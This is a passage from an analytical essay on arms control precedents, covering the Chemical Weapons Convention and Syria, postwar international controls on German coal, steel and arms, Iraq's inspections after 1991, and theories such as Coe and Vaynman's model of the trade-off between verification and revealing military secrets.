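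The penalty did not change Syria's behaviour. President Bashar al-Assad's government never opened its hidden sites. Inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and the work was still slow. In early 2026, the OPCW (2026) counted 19 of the 26 gaps in the Syrian declarations as still open, with more than 100 locations to check and 20 visited since March 2025. In July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights in a decision drafted by Qatar. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the decision as a sign of confidence in the new government. Newsday reports that the new government had shown it was willing to destroy munitions its predecessor had hidden.

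Syria's case shows how much the system depends on the honesty of governments. It also reflects well on the OPCW, whose staff spent more than a decade documenting what was missing from Syria's declaration. Under the Geneva Protocol alone, Syria could have kept all its weapons without declaring them to anyone.

### Poisonings and the disputes of 2025 and 2026

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with one of the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks only six months before the attack. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical, and in 2020 found a related one in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. In 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, but none requested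 a challenge inspection in Russia.

A murderer needs only a few milligrams of such a poison, which a system that counts tonnes cannot find, so it is not surprising that inspectors failed to prevent these attacks. The political problem is harder, because a permanent member of the Security Council could face such accusations without having to admit any inspectors to the suspected laboratories.

Allegations of use in war have also multiplied. The OPCW found the riot-control agent CS in samples Ukraine provided from the front, but did not identify who had used it. In November 2025 Oman joined 23 countries in accusing Israeli forces of using chemical materials and riot-control agents against Palestinians, according to the Omani Foreign Ministry's *Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons* (2025). Israel is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not have to admit OPCW inspectors.

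The same month, Wang Daxue, the head of the Chinese delegation, complained that members were increasingly calling votes instead of seeking consensus (China Daily, 2025). He had a point, because an organisation that settles every important question by vote may lose the cooperation of members who keep losing. But the OPCW could name the Syrian air force and suspend Syria only because a majority could act without the consent of Syria and its allies.

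### Inspected but not owned

| Question | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | British draft, 1933 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the dangerous thing? | States, which may keep the weapons as well as the factories | States and private firms; nobody may hold purely military substances except for protection and research | Nobody may hold the weapons; states and private firms keep their plants, and the OPCW owns none |
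| Does control reach civilian industry? | No | On paper, through a ban on hostile intent | Yes, through yearly declarations and visits |
| What may inspectors do? | There are none | Investigate an alleged attack | Visit declared plants, investigate alleged attacks and, on a member's demand, search any site |
| Can a veto block enforcement? | There is no enforcing body | Left open; penalties were to be settled later | Not inside the OPCW, but it can in the Security Council |
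| Are all states bound? | Only parties, and only towards one another | All parties, on equal terms | All parties, on equal terms |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best working precedent for inspecting a dual-use industry in every country, including the great powers. The IAEA also inspects civilian plants, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their bombs. By the 1990s, however, the strongest armies had better weapons than gas and lost little by giving it up, so the Convention's success does not show that they would accept the same inspections for a weapon they still valued.

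The Convention's rules for Schedule 1 chemicals come close to the principle of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed making an unauthorised plant illegal whatever its owner intended. Outside small laboratories, a country may make these chemicals only at a few declared facilities, so an undeclared factory producing sarin is itself a violation. For the rest of the chemical industry, the OPCW still has to judge what the chemicals are for, the kind of task that led the consultants of 1946 to propose international ownership.

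## Control of German arms and heavy industry after 1945

The deepest controls that came into force in the 1940s applied only to Germany. The Allies wanted to control everything Germany might need to fight another war, including coal and steel, which no arms treaty counts as weapons. A reader looking for precedents won't find these controls by searching weapon by weapon. In 1949 six governments gave an international authority the power to decide how much coal and steel from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, had to be exported. By 1952 France, West Germany and four neighbours had pooled their coal and steel and signed a treaty to merge most of their armed forces and license their arms factories.

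### The first attempt, after 1919

The victors of the First World War had already tried to keep Germany disarmed. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. An Inter-Allied commission supervised the conversion of arms factories to civilian work, and the German government had to tell it where the remaining factories and arms depots were.

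*From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner 1992), a United Nations study of arms control after wars, lists poor data, uncooperative German officials and irregular armed groups among the inspectors' problems. From 1921 the German army worked secretly with Soviet Russia, where it later trained with banned weapons. In 1926 the army told the civilian government about its secret programmes and won the government's cooperation. The inspectors left in February 1927, and Hitler's government rearmed openly in the 1930s.

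Tanner concludes that the policy divided the Allies and made the peace less stable. He argues more generally that controls imposed on a defeated state do not become lasting agreements, because they rest on coercion. American planners in 1945 concluded instead that the Allies needed to enforce disarmament for longer and that the United States had to take part.

### Byrnes's treaty to keep Germany disarmed

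At the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945, a draft statement of the occupation's aims included eliminating or controlling all German industry that could serve military production, according to papers published by the US State Department. A State Department briefing paper for the conference, *Treaty for Demilitarization of Germany with Commitment to Use United States Forces*, argued that a four-power treaty would calm Soviet fears that the West would rebuild Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union after the occupation ended.

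James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, proposed a German disarmament treaty to the other foreign ministers in Paris at the end of April 1946, six weeks before Baruch presented the American atomic plan. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France would keep Germany disarmed for 25 years, with an option to renew. They would set up a joint inspection system backed by military force (Time's *Things to Come*). The preamble promised enforcement for as long as world peace and security required (Press Association's *Plan for Total Disarmament and Demobilisation*). Byrnes offered a similar treaty for Japan. Britain and France agreed in principle, but Molotov objected to putting the German treaty on the agenda (Papers Past's *Future Control of Germany*).

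Soviet officials criticised the draft in private that June. An extract from their comments, published by LSE (1946), shows that Nikolai Shvernik, the Soviet head of state, thought it would weaken control over German disarmament. Vladimir Dekanozov, a diplomat, complained that it would replace the Allied Control Council, which had full authority in occupied Germany, with a commission whose functions were undefined. Another comment called majority voting especially dangerous and proposed that, if the four powers disagreed, any one of them could act alone to stop German rearmament. It also suggested a term of 50 years.

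These critics wanted more control over Germany. In the atomic talks of the same month, Gromyko proposed to leave enforcement with the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Both positions would have kept other governments from deciding what the Soviet Union could do, even though they look inconsistent. The veto would have protected it from penalties under an atomic treaty, and a right to act alone would have let it move against Germany without Western consent.

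Byrnes raised the treaty's proposed term to 40 years. In an October 1946 speech, he said that doubt about American policy had twice led other countries to miscalculate, and that the treaty would remove that doubt (Byrnes, 1946, *Address by Secretary of State Byrnes*). His successor, George Marshall, pressed for a decision in Moscow in April 1947. Papers Past's *Keeping Germany Disarmed* reports that Marshall also wanted the treaty's prohibitions written into the peace treaty so that they would become German law.

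The Moscow talks failed. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover reparations, the Ruhr, and the removal of Nazis from public life, as well as disarmament. Marshall accused Molotov of sabotage and said, "This means no treaty" (Papers Past's *Preventing German Rearmament*). The four governments also disagreed about which factories to remove. According to the US State Department's *Report by the Coordinating Committee to the Council of Foreign Ministers* (1947), all of them would eliminate the first of three official categories of war plants, but only France and the Soviet Union insisted on a date for eliminating the other two.

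### The Ruhr Authority

The Western powers then went ahead in their own zones. In early 1949 the United States, Britain and France created a Military Security Board, whose inspectors watched for forbidden military activity and industry in western Germany. On 28 April they joined Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in setting up an International Authority for the Ruhr. Nearly every heavy weapon needs steel, and the steelworks of the time needed coke made from coal, so a body that controlled coal, coke and steel could restrict many kinds of armament at once.

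The *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (CVCE, 1949) describes the arrangement as "an international control in the Ruhr". France, Britain, the United States and Germany had three votes each, and the three smaller countries had one each. Most decisions needed only eight of the fifteen votes, so no single country could veto them. The occupying powers cast Germany's votes until they judged that a German government had taken on its duties under the agreement.

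The Authority's main task was to divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German use and export. It set the minimum amounts Germany had to make available for export, taking account of Germany's essential needs and separate Allied limits on steel production. It could also order changes to tariffs, transport charges or prices that unfairly kept foreign buyers from these goods. To check the figures, it could question officials and private firms, examine their records and visit their installations.

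The Authority's powers over armaments were to come later. During the occupation, the occupiers could stop the supply of coal, coke or steel to any industry they had banned or limited for security reasons. When the occupation ended, this power would pass to an international body named in the peace settlement or another treaty, or to the Authority if there was no such body. If it passed to the Authority, only the six founding governments, which did not include Germany, could use it. The agreement also provided for some Allied powers over investment, management and concentrated ownership to continue after the occupation, but left open whether the Authority, the Military Security Board or another body would hold them.

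If a future German government disobeyed, the six could declare it in default by a majority of their own votes, after giving it a chance to explain. They would then recommend measures, which the Allies would apply under whatever treaties existed by then.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also proposed controlling a raw material at the source, by having an agency own uranium, which had few other uses. The governments that created the Ruhr Authority left the mines and mills with their owners and gave the Authority a say in where the output went. Coal and steel were too important to ordinary life for the Allies to treat every steelworks as a sign of danger. To tell whether steel would become tanks or tractors, inspectors would still have had to follow it to the factory that used it.

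West Germany at first had only an observer at the International Authority for the Ruhr. In November 1949 its government declared that it would apply for membership, on the understanding that it would face no special conditions, according to the Tractatenblad (1951), the Dutch official treaty series. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement for the establishment of an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949) gives 10 February 1953 as the date the agreement ended. The occupation lasted until 1955, after the agreement had ended, so the Authority never received the disarmament powers its founders had planned to give it.

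### Schuman's alternative

The Ruhr Authority placed German industry under the supervision of Germany's customers and competitors, and West Germans had little reason to support it once they had a government of their own. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other European countries could join. He argued that shared production would make a war between France and Germany "materially impossible". Some Germans suspected that little had changed. CVCE's document collection *The International Authority for the Ruhr* includes a German cartoon from June 1950 that shows Schuman as a jailer leading a small chained German, who asks where they are going.

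France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries signed the *Treaty constituting the European Coal and Steel Community* in April 1951. The treaty put French and German mines under the same rules and created a High Authority, whose members could not take instructions from governments. The Authority could demand information from companies, check it, and fine firms that broke the rules. It could also set production quotas in a severe slump and help allocate supplies in a shortage, although some of these decisions needed the member governments' consent.

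The treaty did not change who owned the companies, so it did not create international ownership of the kind proposed in the atomic plans. It controlled war industry indirectly. A government that wanted to build up its steelworks for a secret war effort would have had to hide the investment from officials of five other nationalities, and from competitors who could complain. But the High Authority did not track steel into arms factories, and the Community had no forces to stop a government from seizing the mines on its own territory. The American consultants of 1946 had worried about the same kind of seizure and planned to spread atomic plants across countries, but coal mines cannot be moved.

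Schuman therefore exaggerated when he said that war between France and Germany would become "materially impossible". The Community made preparations for war harder to hide and more costly, and it gave French and German companies customers they did not want to lose. It also gave West Germany a reason to accept controls by granting it equal standing, which the Ruhr Authority had never done.

### Common forces and licensed arms factories

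The Korean War began seven weeks after Schuman's announcement, and the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend Western Europe. France did not want a German national army, so it proposed a European one. On 27 May 1952 the six countries signed a treaty for a European Defence Community.

The treaty placed most of its members' forces under joint institutions led by a Commissariat. Soldiers would serve in national units of about 13,000 men, under multinational commands. Members could keep separate forces for some purposes, such as defending their colonies.

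The treaty forbade anyone to make, import or export war material, build prototypes or do technical research on weapons without a licence from the Commissariat. The list covered machine-guns, artillery, tanks, warships, military aircraft and ammunition, as well as atomic, biological and chemical weapons, but not hunting guns or small calibres. Any plant with a new licence to make military propellants would have a permanent inspector. The Commissariat's agents could check what arms companies told them, and a court could fine a firm up to fifty times the value of goods it had made or traded illegally. The Commissariat would also place the contracts for the common forces, usually with the lowest bidder from any member country.

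In "strategically exposed areas", which in practice meant West Germany, making any weapon on a second list required the unanimous approval of the member governments. A single government could thus prevent West Germany from making these weapons. The effect of a veto on a system of control depends on what happens when members cannot agree. Here a veto would have kept a prohibition in place, whereas in the Security Council it protects a violator from action.

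The European Defence Community treaty went further towards international management of conventional weapons than any official scheme since the French air proposals of 1932. It would have placed France's arms factories under the same licensing system as Germany's, which helped to defeat it. Many French politicians accepted limits on German forces but not the loss of their own national army. The treaty failed in the French parliament in August 1954, and Italy never ratified it (Wikipedia's *Treaty establishing the European Defence Community*).

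### What West Germany renounced in 1954

The replacement took two months. West Germany would have a national army and join both NATO and Western European Union (WEU), an alliance of the six countries and Britain. The seven governments signed protocols in Paris on 23 October 1954, reproduced in FCDO (1955), that limited the forces they placed under NATO on the European mainland in peacetime. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force there, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most of the other governments except in an overseas emergency.

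The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, pledged that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It would also not make long-range or guided missiles, strategic bombers, certain naval mines, warships over 3,000 tons or submarines over 350 tons. Western European Union members could relax the restrictions on this second group by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it.

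German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) summarises the atomic promise as a renunciation of development, production and use, but the declaration covered only manufacture on West German soil. It therefore did not prevent West Germany from holding weapons made elsewhere or helping another country to build them. When a British MP asked that November for an extra protocol on possession, Anthony Eden, by then foreign secretary, replied that the existing controls on stocks were adequate (Hansard (1954)).

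In January 1957 the French and West German defence ministers secretly agreed to cooperate on all kinds of weapons, including atomic ones, and Italy joined them in a further agreement that November. The parties told WEU only afterwards, according to the historian Raflik in *Arms control*. The nuclear part of this cooperation ended in 1958, when Charles de Gaulle came to power in France.

### The Agency and its limits

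An Agency for the Control of Armaments, based in Paris, had to check that West Germany was not making forbidden weapons and that all seven members kept their stocks of heavier weapons in mainland Europe within agreed levels. The stock controls covered guns over 90 millimetres, tanks, missiles and combat aircraft. The Agency reported violations to the WEU Council, which could decide by majority what to do.

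The protocols also barred the Agency from working in Britain and left NATO to inspect forces and depots under NATO command. Since West Germany placed nearly all its combat forces under NATO, the Agency could inspect little of the army that had worried France. It had to direct its checks to finished weapons and components, "not to processes", and keep out of civilian production. Within these limits, its inspectors had a right of free access to plants and depots on demand.

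The Agency for the Control of Armaments had about fifty staff, some twenty of them weapons experts, according to its *Note d'information sur l'Agence pour le contrôle des armements de l'UEO* (1971). In fifteen years it processed nearly 15,000 records from governments' annual declarations and carried out about 850 on-site inspections, a little more than one a week across six countries. Inspection teams usually had three experts. They always warned the government first, which weakened the right of access on demand. At a depot, they compared its accounts with the government's declaration, then counted the weapons or checked a sample. To verify that a factory was not making a banned weapon, they looked for signs of forbidden work, or tracked quantities if the product also had civilian uses.

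Early visits in France showed why counting mattered, because inspectors found considerable differences between the stocks declared for 1957 and those in the depots' own records. The differences did not necessarily mean cheating. To reduce them, the inspectors suggested sending out a simpler questionnaire, and sending it earlier. They also wanted the French to accept that the visits were real inspections, as the WEU Council had decided, and not "exercises" (CVCE's *Armaments control*).

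Private arms companies were harder to inspect. In December 1957 the seven governments signed a convention to protect firms from damage caused by inspections and to let a tribunal rule if a firm refused entry. Five years later, France, Italy and the Netherlands had still not ratified it (Hansard (1962)). It was still not in force in 1971. A minister admitted in Hansard's *Western European Union (Armaments Control)* that the Agency employed no experts on nuclear weapons in 1962.

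The most serious obstruction came from the countries that had asked for the controls. France would not let inspectors into its nuclear sites, arguing that deterrence was a matter of national sovereignty, although the protocols gave the other members a vote on the size of any stocks it kept on the mainland. Britain claimed that its depots on the mainland belonged to NATO. West Germany armed more slowly than planned and finished its twelve divisions only at the end of 1963. Raflik credits the Agency with restoring trust between France and Germany. The Agency probably helped, but so did the Coal and Steel Community and the American troops stationed in West Germany.

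In its 1971 note, the Agency for the Control of Armaments called itself the world's only working laboratory of arms control, ignoring the IAEA, which had inspected nuclear sites for years. The note is more useful on how inspection improves with practice. Inspectors learn how a country's depots and industry normally look, so they notice changes more easily. The Agency suggested that governments beginning to disarm could rely at first on the weapons they still had, and on inspection once it had become more reliable. Tanner dates the end of the controls on German rearmament to 1986, but the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons remained, and Germany confirmed it in the reunification treaty of 1990.

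### Iraq after 1991

The victors of the Gulf War also imposed disarmament on a state they had not fully occupied. Tanner explains that occupying all of Iraq would have exceeded the Security Council's mandate, and that the American government feared the country might break up. On 3 April 1991 the Council therefore made it a condition of the ceasefire that Iraq give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles. A Special Commission and the IAEA could inspect any site, and economic sanctions would stay until the Council agreed to lift them. The veto again helped control, since any one permanent member could keep the sanctions in place. Inspectors uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, which routine IAEA visits had missed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. But Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years,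 and they left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002 and left again before the American-led invasion of March 2003. The invaders found no stocks of banned weapons. Inspection and sanctions had disarmed Iraq more thoroughly than its enemies believed, but they did not trust its denials because of its long record of concealment.

### Does deep control need defeat or integration?

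| Question | Byrnes draft, 1946 | Ruhr Authority, 1949 | Coal and Steel Community, 1951 | European Defence Community, 1952 | WEU Agency, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the dangerous thing? | Germany may have no arms | The owners keep the mines and mills; the Authority divides the output | States and firms, under common rules | Joint institutions run most forces; arms factories need licences | States and firms |
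| Does control reach civilian industry? | Only to prevent arms production | Yes | Yes | In part, where listed products have civilian uses | No |
| What may inspectors do? | Check that Germany stays disarmed | Examine witnesses, records and plants | Check companies' information | Check arms firms, with permanent inspectors in new propellant plants | Count stocks and visit factories, but not in Britain or NATO depots |
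| Can a veto block enforcement? | Yes, because the four powers must agree on action | No | No, though some decisions need governments' consent | No; a single state can block some licences | No |
| Are all states bound? | Only Germany | Only Germany | Six states, on equal terms | Six states, with extra limits in exposed areas | Seven states, but only West Germany renounces weapons |

The first two schemes date from the 1940s. Both combined far-reaching obligations with an international body to police them, the features that made the atomic plans radical in Zaidi and Dafoe's account. They would contradict the claim that no other armaments drew such proposals, except that they bound only one defeated country and the Ruhr Authority dealt with coal and steel, not armaments. The claim is easiest to defend if it refers only to schemes meant for every state, including the great powers.

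The German cases suggest that states accept international control over what a basic industry produces, and who may have its products, only when they have lost a war or are joining their economies and armies together. Only the Ruhr Authority and the Coal and Steel Community gained such power, the first through defeat and the second through integration. The Baruch Plan asked for similar power without either condition and failed. Three cases are too few to prove much, and the pattern does not hold for inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into factories in China, India and the United States, and none of the three joined it because of a defeat or as a step towards merging with the others.

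Neither defeat nor integration was enough by itself. Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991 had been defeated, but both resisted their inspectors. France helped to found the Coal and Steel Community but rejected a shared army, then kept the Western European Union's inspectors out of its nuclear sites. Integration may also have been partly a result of trust, since the Community's six members already feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection when they began to pool their industries.

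## Theories of what arms control agreements share and how they differ

General theories of arms control try to explain why governments limited battleships but not bombers, and why they admitted inspectors to chemical plants but not to biological laboratories. Theorists in the early 1960s focused on what limits on weapons were supposed to achieve. More recent theories focus on how much inspections would reveal about cheating and how much they would reveal about everything else. These newer theories explain much of the record but have trouble explaining the cases of aircraft, steel and biological weapons.

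### What arms control is for

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that served to make war less likely, limit the damage if war came, or cut the cost of preparing for it. *Arms Control: 1960, 1990, 2020*, a later article in the journal *Daedalus*, repeats this definition. Reducing the number of weapons was not an aim in itself. Schelling and Halperin thought governments could sometimes make war less likely by building more of a certain weapon, such as missiles that would survive a surprise attack, because an enemy would then gain little by firing first.

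Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in London, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in the same year and paid more attention to the politics between rivals. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) still favors an approach like his, which covers both the political and technical sides of arms control, over calculations of strategic stability. Other writers of the time had narrower goals. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) reprints a definition from 1960–61 in which the goal is only an equilibrium between retaliatory forces, and eliminating them is dismissed as sentimental.

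The three aims fit the agreements of the period fairly well. The Geneva Protocol tried to limit the damage of war, and the Washington Naval Treaty mainly cut the cost of preparing for it. But an agreement can serve one aim while undermining another. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race*, the limits on battleships helped navies shift money and attention to aircraft carriers, which seriously affected the war in the Pacific.

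Schelling and Halperin's phrase "potential enemies" also leaves out a good deal. *Arms Control and Arms Race* explains that scholars normally reserve the term "arms control" for restraints that each side accepts because the other does, which excludes disarmament that victors impose by force. On this definition the Treaty of Versailles, the Ruhr Authority and the disarmament of Iraq are not arms control, so a search for precedents only among arms control agreements will miss some of the deepest controls that ever came into force.

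Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued that a list of aims was not enough. If the main purpose of arms control is to prevent war, nobody can say which weapons to limit without a theory of why wars start. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, works out what follows from three such theories:

- If arms makers and other groups with an interest in war push governments into it, the remedy is disarmament, which weakens those groups. The campaigners against private arms firms in the 1930s thought this way.
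- If certain weapons cause wars by rewarding whoever attacks, the remedy is stability. Governments should limit those weapons and keep the ones that favour defence.
- If certain states cause wars, the remedy is advantage. Peaceful states should use agreements to stay stronger than aggressive ones, as Byrnes wanted to do with Germany in 1946.

Maurer finds that successful agreements have usually served more than one of these purposes. The Washington treaty promoted stability because its limits on Pacific bases made it harder for either side to attack across the ocean. It also gave the United States and Britain an advantage over Japan.

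The rival atomic plans of 1946 did badly by this standard. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report aimed at stability and the Soviet draft convention at disarmament, but each would also have given an advantage to the country that produced it. A government that feared its rival more than it feared atomic weapons had no reason to accept either plan.

Stability is the hardest of the three purposes to put into a treaty, because the parties have to decide which weapons favour attack. At the Disarmament Conference, Britain, France and the United States called aircraft carriers essentially defensive. Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union called them offensive because they were useful for surprise attacks. Stability also doesn't fully explain the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their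 joint dominance of world politics.

### Morgan's general theory

Zaidi and Dafoe cite Patrick Morgan's "Elements of a General Theory of Arms Control" for their claim that no other armaments prompted plans like the atomic ones in the 1940s. Morgan opens with an observation by Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the first limits on Soviet and American nuclear missiles in 1972. Smith noticed that the talks had a lot in common with the Washington naval conference fifty years earlier.

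Morgan defines "arms" broadly, to include weapons and all the resources and arrangements that states need to create, maintain, deploy and use them. Control measures can act on any part of this system. They differ greatly in complexity, difficulty and effect, and governments can design them for almost any purpose. But they all operate within relations between states. Because those relations are why states arm, Morgan thinks a theory of arms control has to connect it to international politics in general.

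The classification in *Arms Control and Arms Race* helps sort the variety that Morgan describes. Some agreements fit one rivalry, as the Washington treaty did with its ratios. Others, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, set rules for all states. Still others are supplier cartels, in which the leading producers agree not to sell a technology to outsiders. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western countries founded in 1987, is the clearest example, and the arms-trade convention of 1919 would have worked much the same way if the United States had joined. The categories can overlap. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly universal membership but gives different duties to states with and without nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan proposed a general agreement, but its success depended on a single rivalry.

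Zaidi and Dafoe cite Morgan's whole chapter (pages 15 to 40), without quoting it, to support the claim that atomic control was unique. His framework gives that claim little support and in one respect makes it harder to defend. If "arms" include the resources behind weapons, then the coal and steel of the Ruhr were arms, and the Ruhr Authority becomes a rival case from the same decade, although it bound only Germany. Morgan also treats differences between measures as differences of degree. On such a scale, the atomic plans were extreme but still comparable to others. A general theory cannot establish whether anyone in the 1940s proposed something equally far-reaching, which is a question for historians.

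### Revealing enough without revealing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, even though arming is expensive. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its armed forces in 2016. If two rivals could agree in advance on the settlement that an arms race would eventually force on them, both would save the money they would have spent on the race.

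Coe and Vaynman argue that the real obstacle to arms control agreements is what else a rival would see while checking for cheating. Inspectors who visit a base to check that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. The obstacle is usually said to be each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a government can prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival look.

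Their model has two states, A and B. In each round, A either starts a conflict or offers B a settlement of their disputes. The conflict can be a war, sanctions or an arms race. B chooses whether to admit monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in new weapons. A weapons programme costs B something in every round and may not succeed. A may detect the programme before it succeeds, and is more likely to if B has admitted monitors. But the monitors may also improve A's prospects in a conflict.

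A deal has to pass two tests. The transparency requirement is that B must not gain by arming in secret. For a deal without inspectors, Coe and Vaynman write it as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that its programme succeeds in a given round, W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the programme. On the left, S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal. A can offer B up to that amount for complying, and can withdraw it if A discovers the cheating. The expression in square brackets is the chance of discovery, either because the new weapons appear or because A detects the programme first, with probability τ. δ is slightly less than one because both states value the future slightly less than the present.

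If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which has no inspectors. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, and the deal must also meet the security requirement. A must not learn so much that it would rather use the information against B than keep the deal. If A becomes too strong while B can still expel the inspectors and arm openly, no division of the benefits can satisfy both.

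In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could report on cheating without learning anything else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat and even if monitoring were imperfect. Their online appendix shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and it reduces the model's endless rounds to a single choice. Suppose peace is worth 100 points, which A and B can divide however they like.

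B can break the deal in two ways. Arming in secret brings it 80 points if nobody notices and 20 if inspectors catch it. Expelling the inspectors and arming openly brings it 50. A can break the deal by turning on B, which is worth 40 points to A if it knows nothing about B's weaknesses. Inspections raise this by as much as 30 points, in proportion to how thorough they are.

If inspectors have an even chance of catching B, secret arming is worth 50 points to B on average, the same as expelling them. B therefore wants at least 50 points from the deal, and A wants at least 55 because it has learned enough to expect that much from a conflict. Together they need 105 points but have only 100 to share.

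| Chance of catching B | B wants at least | A wants at least | Total needed (100 available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 25% | 65 | 47.5 | 112.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 105 |
| 75% | 50 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 70 | 120 |

Weaker inspections raise the total number of points the two states need, because B gains more from arming secretly. Stronger inspections also raise it, because A learns more while B can still expel the inspectors. No level of monitoring brings the total down to 100. If the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, A would accept 40 points at every level of monitoring. If the inspectors also had an even chance of catching B, the two states would need only 90 points in total and could make a deal.

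### The evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman look for this trade-off in three different settings. The first is Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors for years even though it had given up its banned programmes by 1996. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, they attribute this to the regime's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting coup plots at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam personally, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. Inspectors who checked these places thoroughly would have learned how to reach him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

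The most telling evidence from the years between the world wars comes from Britain. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low some stocks of war material had fallen, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise. When Lord Stanhope rejected on-the-spot inspection of arms factories in 1935, he gave Parliament other reasons, but he could hardly have mentioned the low stocks. The United States similarly worried about showing Japan its defences in the Philippines.

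Warships did not pose this problem, because the British, American and French governments all expected to learn about a new battleship without sending inspectors. They could therefore make a closed deal.

Coe and Vaynman compare Cold War negotiations that failed with similar ones that succeeded. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it easier for each side to observe the other. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles were small and carried on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors access to fewer places. At one Soviet factory, inspectors used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones.

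The theory also fits cases that Coe and Vaynman do not discuss. In 1949 the Soviet Union objected that a United Nations census of armed forces would serve Western intelligence. The British delegate called the charge absurd, but two years later the CIA analysed which side would gain more "collateral" information from such a census. In 2001 the American government objected that the biological weapons protocol would catch too few violations and expose too many secrets, which is almost exactly the trade-off in the theory. The Baruch Plan's opening survey of raw materials raised the same problem for the Soviet Union.

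But the Soviet position in 1935 is hard to reconcile with the theory. Coe and Vaynman expect secretive states to lose most from inspection. The Soviet Union was far more secretive than Britain, yet it wanted inspectors in arms factories and Britain did not. The theory can explain this if it depends on the particular secret a government is keeping rather than its general secretiveness, but such secrets are hard to identify before the archives open, which makes the theory less useful for prediction.

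The arms races in the three settings make up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races in which the trade-off appeared, not how much spending the trade-off caused. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that adversaries have to be willing to negotiate before monitoring becomes a concern. Monitoring also cannot explain why Japan left the naval treaties.

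Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out one way round the trade-off, which they mention in a footnote. The powers of the 1920s could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Any vehicle factory would then have been evidence of cheating, and spies could have found it without inspectors. But the world would have had to do without lorries. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's ban on unauthorised atomic plants followed the same logic, but avoided most of the comparable loss by letting an international authority run such plants.

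### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so the label "dual use" explains little by itself. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe break the idea into two parts. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, which depends partly on its cost.

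The two parts correspond to the two requirements in Coe and Vaynman's model. If outsiders cannot easily tell a weapon from a civilian product, they need closer inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is widespread, inspectors will also see many other things. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check for armed drones may also learn commercial secrets about how the country makes its other drones.

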